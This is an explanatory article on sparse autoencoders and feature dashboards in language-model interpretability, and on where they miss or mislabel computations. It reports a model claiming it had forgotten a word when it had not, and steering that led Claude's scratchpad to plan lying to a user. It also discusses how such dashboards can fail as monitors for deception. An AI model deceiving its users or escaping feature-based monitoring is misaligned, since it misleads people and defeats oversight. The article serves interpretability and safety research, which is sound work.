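# Which kinds of computation inside language models feature dashboards fail to show

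## What does a feature dashboard show, and how is it made?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, produce text by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Training sets the rules of that arithmetic, but the finished model comes with no explanation of what the numbers stand for. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work this out. One of their standard tools is the feature dashboard, a page that describes a single internal unit of a model by showing the passages of text that activate it most, the output tokens it promotes, and a short label, usually written by another language model. Researchers read these pages to learn which concepts a model works with. Some also hope to find things that the model's output leaves out, such as a plan, deception, or recognition that the conversation is a test. Whether dashboards can show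 these things depends a good deal on how researchers make them.

### What there is to look at inside a model

A model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back, so the vector at each position is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it in a way that comes down to

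rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where rᵢ is the residual stream after layer i, aᵢ is what the attention block adds and mᵢ is what the MLP adds. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary, and so gets a score (a logit) for each possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position, for instance the residual stream after layer 9 at the word "bridge".

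Researchers first inspected neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP, and found that many respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. This is possible because most concepts are absent from any given passage, so training can store them as overlapping combinations of neurons. If so, the natural unit would be a direction in activation space, which is a particular mixture of neurons. A feature is such a direction, taken to stand for one concept or function.

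Bricken and colleagues showed that reading a model neuron by neuron could miss a feature. They extracted 4,096 features from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and one of those features responds to Arabic script. When they searched every neuron's top twenty examples for Arabic text, they found only one example.

The case against neurons looks less settled in 2026 than it did then. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons measured MLPs after their final matrix multiplication, which mixes the neurons together. When they measured before that step, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for verbs that agree with their subjects, with all other neurons held at their average values. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) also uses the model's own neurons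 as its units. Most public dashboards still describe features from sparse autoencoders and similar methods.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations using only a few features at a time from a large set, called its dictionary. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer they want to study.

The first half, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a value for each feature i:

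fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of learned weights, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The second half, the decoder, adds up the features' directions dᵢ in proportion to their values, along with a learned constant c:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, where λ sets how strongly feature activity is penalized. This simple form assumes directions of length one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each fᵢ in the penalty by the length of dᵢ. Otherwise, shrinking the values and lengthening the directions to match would lower the penalty and change nothing else.

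A toy case shows the trade-off. Let the activation have two numbers, x = (3, 4), and let the dictionary have three features with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that the encoder weights are w₁ = (1, −1), w₂ = (−2, 1) and w₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the offsets are 0, 0 and −0.5, the constant c is zero and λ = 1. Then:

- f₁ = ReLU(3 − 4) = 0
- f₂ = ReLU(−6 + 4) = 0
- f₃ = ReLU(1.8 + 3.2 − 0.5) = 4.5

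The decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6), which is off by (0.3, 0.4). The squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is 4.5, so the loss is 4.75. Features 1 and 2, with values of 3 and 4, would rebuild the activation exactly, but at a loss of 7. Feature 3 at a value of 5 would also be exact, at a loss of 5. The lowest loss therefore comes from using feature 3 alone and making it slightly too weak. This weakening is a known defect called shrinkage. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews designs intended to fix it. These include TopK, which keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, and JumpReLU, which zeroes everything below a learned threshold and penalises the number of active features rather than their size.

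The loss has no term for whether a feature means anything to a person or whether later layers of the model use it. Researchers have to check both afterwards, and they usually start with the dashboard.

### The panels of a dashboard

The layout comes from Anthropic, which published browsable pages for all the features in its 2023 dictionaries. The *sae vis announcement post* introduced an open-source library for making similar pages. The library offers one view that starts from a feature and another that starts from a prompt and lists the features scoring highest on it. Commenters under the post report using the library at Google DeepMind and at Neuronpedia, a public website that Johnny Lin created. Neuronpedia now lets anyone search 50 million features and other directions, in models from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It also hosts two newer readouts that do not depend on an SAE's dictionary.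 The Jacobian lens lists words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, and natural language autoencoders turn an activation into sentences.

One example is feature 20156 of the 131,072 in a dictionary for layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google DeepMind. It is a feature for dashboards.

The main part of such a page is a list of top-activating examples. To make it, researchers run the model over a corpus, record the feature's value at every token and keep the passages with the highest values. For feature 20156, Neuronpedia used 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each from the Pile, a public collection of text. The page gives the feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active, as 0.003%, or about a hundred tokens in that sample. A page can only show text from its corpus that activates the feature, so the choice of corpus matters. Templeton and colleagues drew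 their examples from the Pile and from Common Crawl, a scrape of the web, and warned that neither contains the chat format in which people use Claude. A newer Neuronpedia page, for Gemma 3 27B, uses 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each from collections of chatbot conversations.

Good dashboards also sample from below the peak. Templeton and colleagues divide the range between zero and the maximum into equal intervals and show random passages from each. The Arabic script feature shows why this is worth doing. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. But the share is 98% where the feature's value is above 5 and only 25% where the feature is barely active. A reader who saw only the top twenty passages would think the feature purer than it is. (How far top examples mislead in general is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

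A histogram then plots how often the feature takes each non-zero value, so a reader can see whether the activations in the top passages are typical of the feature or rare, high ones.

The panel of logit effects shows what the feature does to the output. The effects are the product of the feature's direction and the unembedding matrix. In the toy dictionary, suppose the column for the token "Paris" is (2, 1) and the column for "wrench" is (−1, 0). For each unit of its value, feature 3 then raises the score of "Paris" by 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 and lowers that of "wrench" by 0.6. For feature 20156, the real list is about as clean as these lists get. "Dashboard", with and without a capital or a leading space, scores between 2.02 and 2.17, followed by "dashboards" at 1.60. The suppressed tokens, among them "wine" and "bite", look like noise, and none goes below −0.36. On the Gemma 3 page, the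 promoted tokens, including "VIDED", "Resolved" and "tidy", are noise too, and the highest score is 0.41.

There is a reason for such failures. The multiplication follows only the direct path from the feature to the output and skips every layer in between. In a one-layer model there is almost nothing to skip, and even there Bricken and colleagues list ways in which the scores could overstate a feature's influence; for example, the feature might be active only where other features have already made those tokens very unlikely. In a deep model a feature may exist mainly to feed later layers, and then its direct effects on the vocabulary need not form any pattern. (The same multiplication applied to a whole activation is known as the logit lens.)

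### The automatic label

Nobody can read millions of such pages, so language models write the labels, and for most features the label is all anyone will ever see. Neuronpedia's guide, *SAE Features*, explains that a model is given a feature's top activations and proposes what the feature is about. A model also scores some labels out of 100. Feature 20156 has the label "dashboard" from one model and a longer label from another, about dashboard interfaces and related components in code. The Neuronpedia method behind the shorter label gives the labelling model 24 tokens around each peak and the ten tokens the feature most promotes. Its recent output for another dictionary includes "browser developer tools" and "legal representation", but also "M", "through" and "study what". In one case the label field contains many hundreds of words of the labelling model's deliberation and no label.

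*SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, prints a more careful prompt in full. For each feature, the prompt gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ten passages with the feature's value on each token, five from the top and five drawn at random from the rest. Zhuo and colleagues added the random five because the top passages were often so similar that the labels described their literal wording and missed the feature's more general function. The prompt also lists the ten tokens the feature most promotes and the ten it most suppresses. It gives the layer's depth too, with a hint that shallow layers tend to hold surface features, middle layers abstract ones, and deep layers features that shape the output.

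GPT-5.5 must label the feature in a few words, preferably two to six, and rate its confidence as high, medium or low. The prompt bans vague labels such as "science-related" and reserves the prefix "Say" for features that push towards a particular output. If the evidence is incoherent, GPT-5.5 must answer "Uninterpretable". The best results are labels such as "Binary search loop condition", for a feature that activates only on the <= sign in a binary search. Zhuo and colleagues concede, though, that for abstract features in the middle layers, neither the passages nor the tokens are usually conclusive alone. One would expect much of a model's reasoning to happen in those layers.

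An accurate description of what activates a feature may give little information about its effects. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, notes that features with clear descriptions can have a weak or unexpected influence on the output.

### What the method found in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best early evidence that dashboards can reveal abstract concepts came in May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the activations rebuilt from them accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

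Some of the features were concrete, such as the most famous one, which activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Others were more abstract. One activated on bugs in Python, C and Scheme and on divisions by zero, but not on misspellings in English prose. Another activated on a function's name if the function performed addition, even when it did so only by calling another function. These results suggest that dictionaries contain more than topics and word forms.

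The dictionaries also contained features for security holes and backdoors in code, sycophantic praise, secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns and biding one's time. Templeton and colleagues tested several by steering, which here meant fixing a feature at a chosen value while the model ran. When they fixed the secrecy feature at five times its observed maximum, Claude's scratchpad contained a plan to lie to the user. In another test, they told the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it replied that it had. A feature for internal conflict was active just before that reply. When they fixed this feature at twice its maximum, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget.

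Anthropic's researchers cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, that the existence of such features should surprise nobody, and that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety. The dashboards support this caution. The top examples for the treacherous-turn feature include text about web platforms that bring in advertising once they dominate a market and prosecutors who go back on their word. Those for the biding-time feature read like film dialogue about revenge. These examples show that the model represents betrayal as a subject, but not whether the feature would activate if the model itself betrayed someone. Steering does not settle this either, since interesting effects typically required setting the feature to values outside the range it reached on ordinary text.

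In one example, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which meant getting from the player to his team and city, then to California, then to Sacramento. Templeton and colleagues found features for Kobe Bryant, the Lakers, Los Angeles, California and capitals, and removing any of them weakened the correct answer. So a dictionary can contain the intermediate steps of an inference that the model never writes out. Templeton and colleagues called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps with the same analysis.

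### Three ways to miss a computation

Suppose a company uses a language model to check its invoices. The model approves an invoice with the wrong total, even though its activations carry the information that the total is wrong. An investigator goes through the feature dashboards and finds nothing.

This could be an omission, where the dictionary has no feature for a total that does not add up. It could be a misdescription, where the dictionary has the feature but the corpus passages that activate it most are news reports about accounting fraud. The feature is then labeled "financial scandals", and the investigator assumes it is active because the document is about money. Or it could be a search failure, where the feature is accurately labeled "arithmetic discrepancy" but is only the 300th most active on that invoice, and the investigator read only the top twenty.

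The Claude 3 Sonnet study contains examples close to each of these problems. Claude could list every London borough, yet the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. A missing feature does not prove that the information is missing from the rebuilt activation, because several broader features can together specify the same thing. Misdescription is harder to detect. A possible case is a feature whose top examples are dialogue snippets involving interviewers, secretaries and game characters. Setting it to a strongly negative value made Claude drop its assistant persona and answer more like a person, an effect that would be hard to guess from the examples. The search problem appeared on the Kobe Bryant prompt, where the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active and the California feature the 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal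 changed the answer most. Ranking features by their estimated effect on the answer put eight of those ten in the top ten.

All three failures look the same to the investigator, but they need different fixes. Fixing an omission requires another dictionary or a method that doesn't use one. Fixing a misdescription requires better examples and tests of what the feature does. A better ranking may be enough to fix a search failure.

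Any catalogue of millions of entries will have some missing and some mislabelled, and isolated errors are little evidence of a flaw in the method. A miss is systematic when the same kind of computation is repeatedly absent, across dictionaries and models, for an identifiable reason. One such reason is rarity. The 2024 study found that a concept had an even chance of its own feature only once its frequency in the training text came close to one divided by the number of live features. The way researchers build dashboards suggests other reasons they might miss reasoning, planning or deception. A corpus of web pages may hold few passages that lead a model to do any of these. Each dashboard page covers one feature at one layer, while a plan may extend over many features and layers. And a labelling model given ten passages may well name the words they share rather than the computation.

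Showing that any of this happens requires independent evidence that the model performs the computation, whether from its behaviour, from a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) or from an intervention. It also requires showing that dashboards fail on the computation more often than on concrete subjects that are equally common in the data. The most convincing evidence would be that the missing computation appears on the dashboard once the suspected cause is removed, for instance by drawing the examples from chats instead of web pages.

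## Do top-activating examples tell us what a feature responds to?

Researchers knew before dashboards for sparse autoencoders existed that changing the corpus can change what a unit appears to represent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied 25 neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. For each neuron, they listed the sentences that activated it most in each of four corpora. People who read these lists found a pattern for about 80% of the neurons, but the pattern depended on the corpus. Neuron 221 seemed to encode three different concepts on three corpora, and the average neuron had about 2.5 patterns. Someone who used only one corpus would have missed the patterns that appeared in the others. The researchers also found corpus-dependent patterns for 33 random directions, which nobody had reason to think were meaningful.

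The top-activating sentences for a direction in BERT tend to resemble each other, whether or not the model uses that direction for anything. This is partly because BERT places sentences with similar content near each other, so the sentences furthest along a direction tend to come from one small region. Which region that is depends on the corpus, since each corpus covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Human readers also added some error, finding patterns in 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

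SAE features should be less prone to this illusion than random directions. A random direction takes some value on every sentence, so some sentences always rank highest, whereas most features are exactly zero on most text. But the top examples for SAE features also depend on the corpus. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of web text in chunks of 256 tokens. In dictionaries of 131,000 features, an average of 15% of the features in each layer never activated. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1% never activated. With chunks of 1,024 tokens, the share of inactive features on the web text fell to 5%. Some features evidently activate only on particular kinds of text or in longer contexts.

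### What twenty passages can miss

Even in a suitable corpus, the top of the list is a biased sample. Suppose that 95% of a feature's activations come from one kind of text and 5% from another, and that the second kind only ever activates it weakly. The twenty highest activations will then all come from the first kind, however large the corpus. Twenty activations drawn at random would include at least one of the second kind with probability

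1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If a use makes up 1% of activations, the probability that twenty random passages include it at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, and raising that to 95% would take 299 passages. One example may not be enough, because a labelling model could easily treat a single odd passage as noise. A use that makes up 5% of activations has only a 26% chance of appearing at least twice in twenty passages. Zhuo and colleagues added five random passages to their labelling prompt, and these would include the 5% use at least once only 23% of the time.

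Sampling by strength works better for finding uses in which the feature activates weakly. A researcher can rank the activations by value, split them into tenths and draw two random passages from each. If a use accounts for 5% of activations and all of them fall in the lowest tenth, it makes up half of that tenth, and at least one of the two passages drawn from it will show that use 75% of the time.

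*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes by a researcher who had also worked on SAEs, discusses the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researcher estimates by eye from Anthropic's graph that fewer than 10% of the feature's activations have anything to do with the bridge. Anthropic also showed passages from the lower intervals, but did not print how many activations each interval held. The researcher asks for those counts, which would take almost no work to add.

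Someone who wants to steer a model towards the bridge can ignore the weak activations, but they matter to someone who wants to shut a model down whenever its "code error" feature is active, because most of the alarms might be false. According to the notes, a higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but would also miss some real errors.

Broader sampling has drawbacks. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on top examples were concise and accurate for those examples but failed to cover the rest. Labels based on random examples covered more, but sometimes captured the strongest activations less well. Sampling from every tenth of the activation distribution could produce labels so broad that they meant little.

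### Features that behave unlike their examples

Examples also leave out similar text on which a feature stays inactive. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on text similar to its own examples. To measure it, they gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen short snippets for each feature, ten from the top of its activation range and five from the rest, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. If seven of the ten activate the feature, its sensitivity is 0.7. The procedure uses no label, so a bad label cannot cause a low score.

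They applied it to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with excellent interpretability scores (at least 0.9 out of 1), 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. So about 6% of the features that look best on a dashboard fail to activate on half or more of the text that resembles their examples. GPT-4.1-mini's imitations of those examples seem to have been good. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for the real examples themselves.

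A rate of 6% is not alarming by itself, but it was measured on the easier cases. Tian and colleagues kept only features that appeared at least fifteen times in 2 million tokens and still activated with the context cut to ten tokens on either side, which left 2,061 of 10,000 features. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. Low sensitivity is a particular problem for safety work, where people may be tempted to conclude that a model is honest because a deception feature is inactive.

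Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, compared feature labels with behaviour by hand, using public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. Some labels matched what the features responded to. For example, a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. But another, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", and so also activated on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, the model ended a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin".

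The feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not activate on "coffee" alone. It activated after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison". A feature labeled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also activated strongly on a photographer's exposure settings, and a feature supposedly about climate change was active on 97% of all tokens. Each label could be a fair summary of the top passages and still give readers the wrong idea of what the feature responds to. A feature labeled as reasoning may likewise respond only to words that usually accompany reasoning.

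Labels were also poor at telling features apart. Layer 18 had five coffee features, with labels ranging from café culture to wine and coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each label, and the matching feature had the highest total activation on only two of the five lists. They acknowledge that these cases are hand-picked and so don't give a failure rate for the whole dictionary. But the cases show that someone who chooses a feature by its label can easily pick the wrong one.

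Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, looked for triggers without a corpus. They built an agent that feeds a model nearly every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and records which ones activate a given feature. For one feature in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia had 45 example passages, in which the main activating token was the English word "the". The scan of 255,994 tokens found 22 that activated the feature, none of which appeared in the 45 passages. They included "InThe", "Nella", "Nel" and related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. The feature seems to respond to ways of writing "in the" across languages, which would be hard to guess from the example passages.

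The same scan found nothing for another feature. The agent then put the word "Despite" before each token, and 39 tokens activated the feature, most strongly "soundness" and "flawless". The feature needs context, so a scan of isolated tokens alone would have made it look dead.

These are selected successes, however, and corpus examples are still a good place to start, even though they are incomplete. Over 100 features, the agent described triggers better when it started from Neuronpedia's examples (a score of 91.4%) than from its own scan (88.5%).

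### What a feature causes

The inputs that activate a feature can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates on sentences about business competition and promotes words related to war. Neither observation is much use alone, but together they suggest a feature for trade wars and bidding wars.

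Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the usual labels, based on activating examples, with two kinds based on the feature's effect on output. They based the first kind on the promoted tokens in the dashboard's panel of logit effects. For the second, they amplified the feature while the model read 32 random snippets and recorded which tokens' scores changed most. The second method runs the model, so it includes effects that pass through later layers.

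They then ran two tests. In the input test, they give a language model the label and have it write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first group activates the feature more on average. In the output test, they generate text while steering the model with the feature and, separately, with each of two random features. They then give a judge model the label and the three sets of text, and it has to pick the set produced with the feature being tested, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

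Labels from activating examples usually scored highest on the input test, and labels from output scored highest on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining the sources did better on both tests. For features in Gemma 2 2B, the combined labels improved on the best single method by 6% to 10%. The main exception was the input test for Llama neurons, where a more elaborate method still came first. That method generates many labels from activating examples and keeps the one that best predicts the activations.

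Most input labels describe a feature's effects incompletely but aren't wildly wrong. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input and output labels by hand for 100 features and found that 41% of the pairs were similar and 13% had no clear relation. In another 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and in the remaining 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together, as with the trade wars. Liu and colleagues report that 70.7% of 215 features had non-equivalent triggers and effects, but their largest group consists of pairs with an intelligible link, such as a feature that activates on tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". Only 7% had no established link.

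A feature's effect on the model's output can also help when the feature has no top-activating examples. In some Gemma 2 dictionaries, up to 29% of features never activated on the text that Neuronpedia used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the tokens these features promote or suppress. In a sample of such features, the prompts activated 62% of those from the residual stream but only 9% of those from MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start marker and one token, so they show that the features can activate but give little evidence of when they would do so in normal use.

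Some features can be understood only from their effect on the model's output. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes one that activates on an unrelated mix of function words and punctuation. The labelling model found no pattern in the passages, but the tokens the feature promoted were "her", "she" and "herself". However, labels based on promoted tokens can only describe effects that show up as words in the vocabulary, so they may fail for a feature that tracks something like position in a text.

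### How labels get their scores

To score a label, researchers give it to a language model and test what the model can predict from it. The common tests are:

- Simulation: the model predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token, and the score is the correlation with the true values.
- Detection: the model reads whole passages and decides which of them activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: the passages have some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.
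- Generation: the model writes new passages that should activate the feature, and researchers count how many do.

A good label needs both high recall and high precision. Recall is the share of the feature's activations that the label covers. Precision is the share of text fitting the label on which the feature is active. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" has perfect recall but poor precision, because it also covers "stop" in other contexts. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" has perfect precision but lower recall, because it leaves out "stop" after "won't".

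The wrong label can get the higher score, as an example with invented numbers shows. EleutherAI's detection test uses 50 passages that activate the feature and 20 random ones that do not. Suppose the score is the average of the model's accuracy on the two groups. With the broad label, the model gets all 50 activating passages right and probably all 20 random ones too, because few random passages contain "stop", so it scores 100%. Now suppose "don't" accounts for 60% of the activations. With the narrow label, the model gets 30 of the 50 activating passages and all 20 random ones right, so it scores 80%. The broad label scores higher even if the feature is inactive on nine out of ten uses of "stop" in ordinary text.

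Replacing the random passages with 20 that contain "stop" in other settings lowers the broad label's score to 50%, no better than guessing, while the narrow label's score stays at 80%. Researchers call such passages hard negatives. Simulation can also overrate broad labels when the test text contains few hard negatives.

Generation tests a label's precision more strictly. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which proposes a structured language for labels, notes that broad labels do badly on generation because they produce text outside the feature's range, while narrow labels do badly on detection. EleutherAI tried generation on 300 labels for GPT-2 features and found that a significant fraction produced no sentences that activated the feature. But generation can overlook a missing use, because a model given the broad "stop" label might write only sentences with "don't", which would not show how the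 feature responds to "won't".

The bias towards recall has persisted through several generations of labelling models. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label features for spotting AI-written text. About half of the labels they checked were nearly perfect. The others tended to be too broad, and the researchers suggest adding hard negatives to fix this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) already includes hard negatives, using passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a test for the coffee problem in which the judge has to use the label to tell a feature's passages from those of named features that are active on much the same text.

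A good score also holds only for the population of text it was measured on, and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) includes that population in its definition of the detection score. A label that scores 95% on web pages would still need to be scored on conversations in which a model is hiding something. A label can also score well at predicting what activates a feature without predicting the feature's effects. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Paulo's group found that several scores for predicting activation were negatively correlated with a score based on intervention.

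### How much better labelling can repair

There is good evidence that the examples and labels are crude, and that better ones would fix most of these problems. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) let agents propose competing explanations and test them on purpose-built prompts. The resulting explanations were better than labels written in one go. Liu and colleagues required each description to pass tests for the feature's trigger, its effect and the link between them. Only 8% of the descriptions for 250 features passed all of these tests at the start, but 80% did after an agent revised them. Many of the coffee labels would probably fail such tests.

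Careful testing takes so much computation that, for now, it is practical only for features somebody already suspects. The agent of Liu and colleagues used about 758,000 language-model tokens per feature, or roughly 100 billion for a dictionary of 131,072 features. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of simple labels at $200 per million features. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, offer a cheaper method that trains a model to write the label directly from the feature's direction, without examples.

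Some errors come from the feature rather than its label. If a feature misses half of the relevant text, an accurate label can describe this gap but cannot make the feature reliable. *DECODE* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing bad labels, traces some of them to the SAE, for example when a feature activates on passages with no common pattern or when two features divide one concept without a clear boundary. It also points out that no feature comes with a correct explanation to check a label against. Scores can therefore only measure how well a label predicts activations on chosen text.

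Features that depend on a computation rather than on wording are harder to identify from examples. Paulo and colleagues showed their labelling model passages of 32 tokens and expected to miss features that depend on longer contexts. Longer passages would help with that, but Paulo and colleagues also observe that to explain a feature by its inputs, the labelling model has to approximate whatever the original model computed up to that point. In the earlier example of the invoice whose total is wrong, a labelling model could receive ten such invoices, all complete, and miss what they have in common unless it thought to add up the figures. It is easy enough to have the labelling model check a sum. But if a feature responds to a flaw in a long argument, or to a conflict between an instruction and something the model inferred forty sentences earlier, the labelling model might name only the topic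 of the passages, even if they were perfectly chosen.

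## What can a sparse dictionary leave out altogether?

Even if every label in a dictionary were accurate, an investigator who read them all could miss a computation that has no feature. The investigator can detect that something is missing by subtracting the SAE's reconstruction from the activation. In the earlier toy dictionary, this left an error of (0.3, 0.4). Real dictionaries leave an error on almost every token, and no dashboard describes it.

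### What the reconstruction leaves over

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined these errors in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map that predicts each number in the error as a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, using 150,000 tokens from the Pile to fit it and about 97,000 others to test it. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, typically about half, depending on the dictionary and the layer. The size of the error alone was easier to predict, with a linear probe explaining between 70% and 95% of its variance.

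The linear part of the error suggests that the SAE mostly fails to learn whole sets of directions. The shrinkage seen in the toy dictionary explains only some of this error. If shrinkage explained all of it, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as the activation (a cosine similarity near 1), but the similarity was about 0.5.

Larger dictionaries reduce the linear part of the error. But in the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active features per token stayed the same. If that trend continues, adding more features will not remove it. The trend may not be general, since the nonlinear part shrank somewhat in other layers. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

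Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear part of the error and another on the nonlinear part to see whether the error contains features that the original SAE had not learned yet. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear part left 59%. Features from the nonlinear part were also about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear part holds fewer ordinary features. Choosing the active features with a slower, more accurate procedure lowered the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

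Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. But the experiments don't identify any particular computation in the error, which could contain steps of reasoning or just uninteresting bookkeeping.

### General features with holes in them

A dictionary can also rebuild an activation perfectly and still lack a feature you would expect. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested dictionaries on the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, they found a feature that seems to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 out of 1. But the feature does not activate on the word "short", even though a linear probe can read the word's first letter from the same activation and the model can name it.

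A second feature, which activates on "short", "SHORT" and other variants, is active instead. Its direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general feature's does. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as the general feature does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model relies on the "starts with S" component of the "short" feature. Ablating the "short" feature lowered the score of the correct letter far more than ablating any other feature. When they removed the "starts with S" component first, ablating the rest of the feature had no significant effect. The narrow feature was supplying the first-letter information in place of the general one, which they call absorption.

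The sparsity penalty causes this. Let the first number in an activation stand for "starts with S" and the second for "short". The word "short" then has the activation (1, 1), and other words beginning with S have (1, 0). Take λ = 1 and compare two dictionaries:

- With directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the SAE needs both features for "short", each at a value of 1. The penalty is 2.
- With directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), it needs only the second feature, at a value of 1.41. The penalty is 1.41.

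Both dictionaries rebuild "short" exactly (apart from rounding), and both rebuild the other S words with a penalty of 1, so training favours the second, which has the lower penalty on "short". In that dictionary, the general feature must be 0 on "short", or the reconstruction would contain too much "starts with S". Encoder weights of (1, −1) for the general feature give ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 on "short" and 1 on the other S words.

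Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss whenever a narrow concept occurs only together with a general one. In their simulation, an SAE with four features recovered four invented concepts when they occurred independently, but learned the pattern above when one concept occurred only alongside another. Penalising or capping the number of active features does not help much, because absorption uses one active feature where two would be needed, which leaves room for another. When the narrow concept accompanied the general one only 95% of the time, the general feature stayed active but was weaker, at 0.67 instead of 1.

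In real models, "A is for Absorption" found absorption in every dictionary it tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The paper probably undercounted, because it included only cases in which the general feature did not activate at all and a single narrow feature had clearly replaced it.

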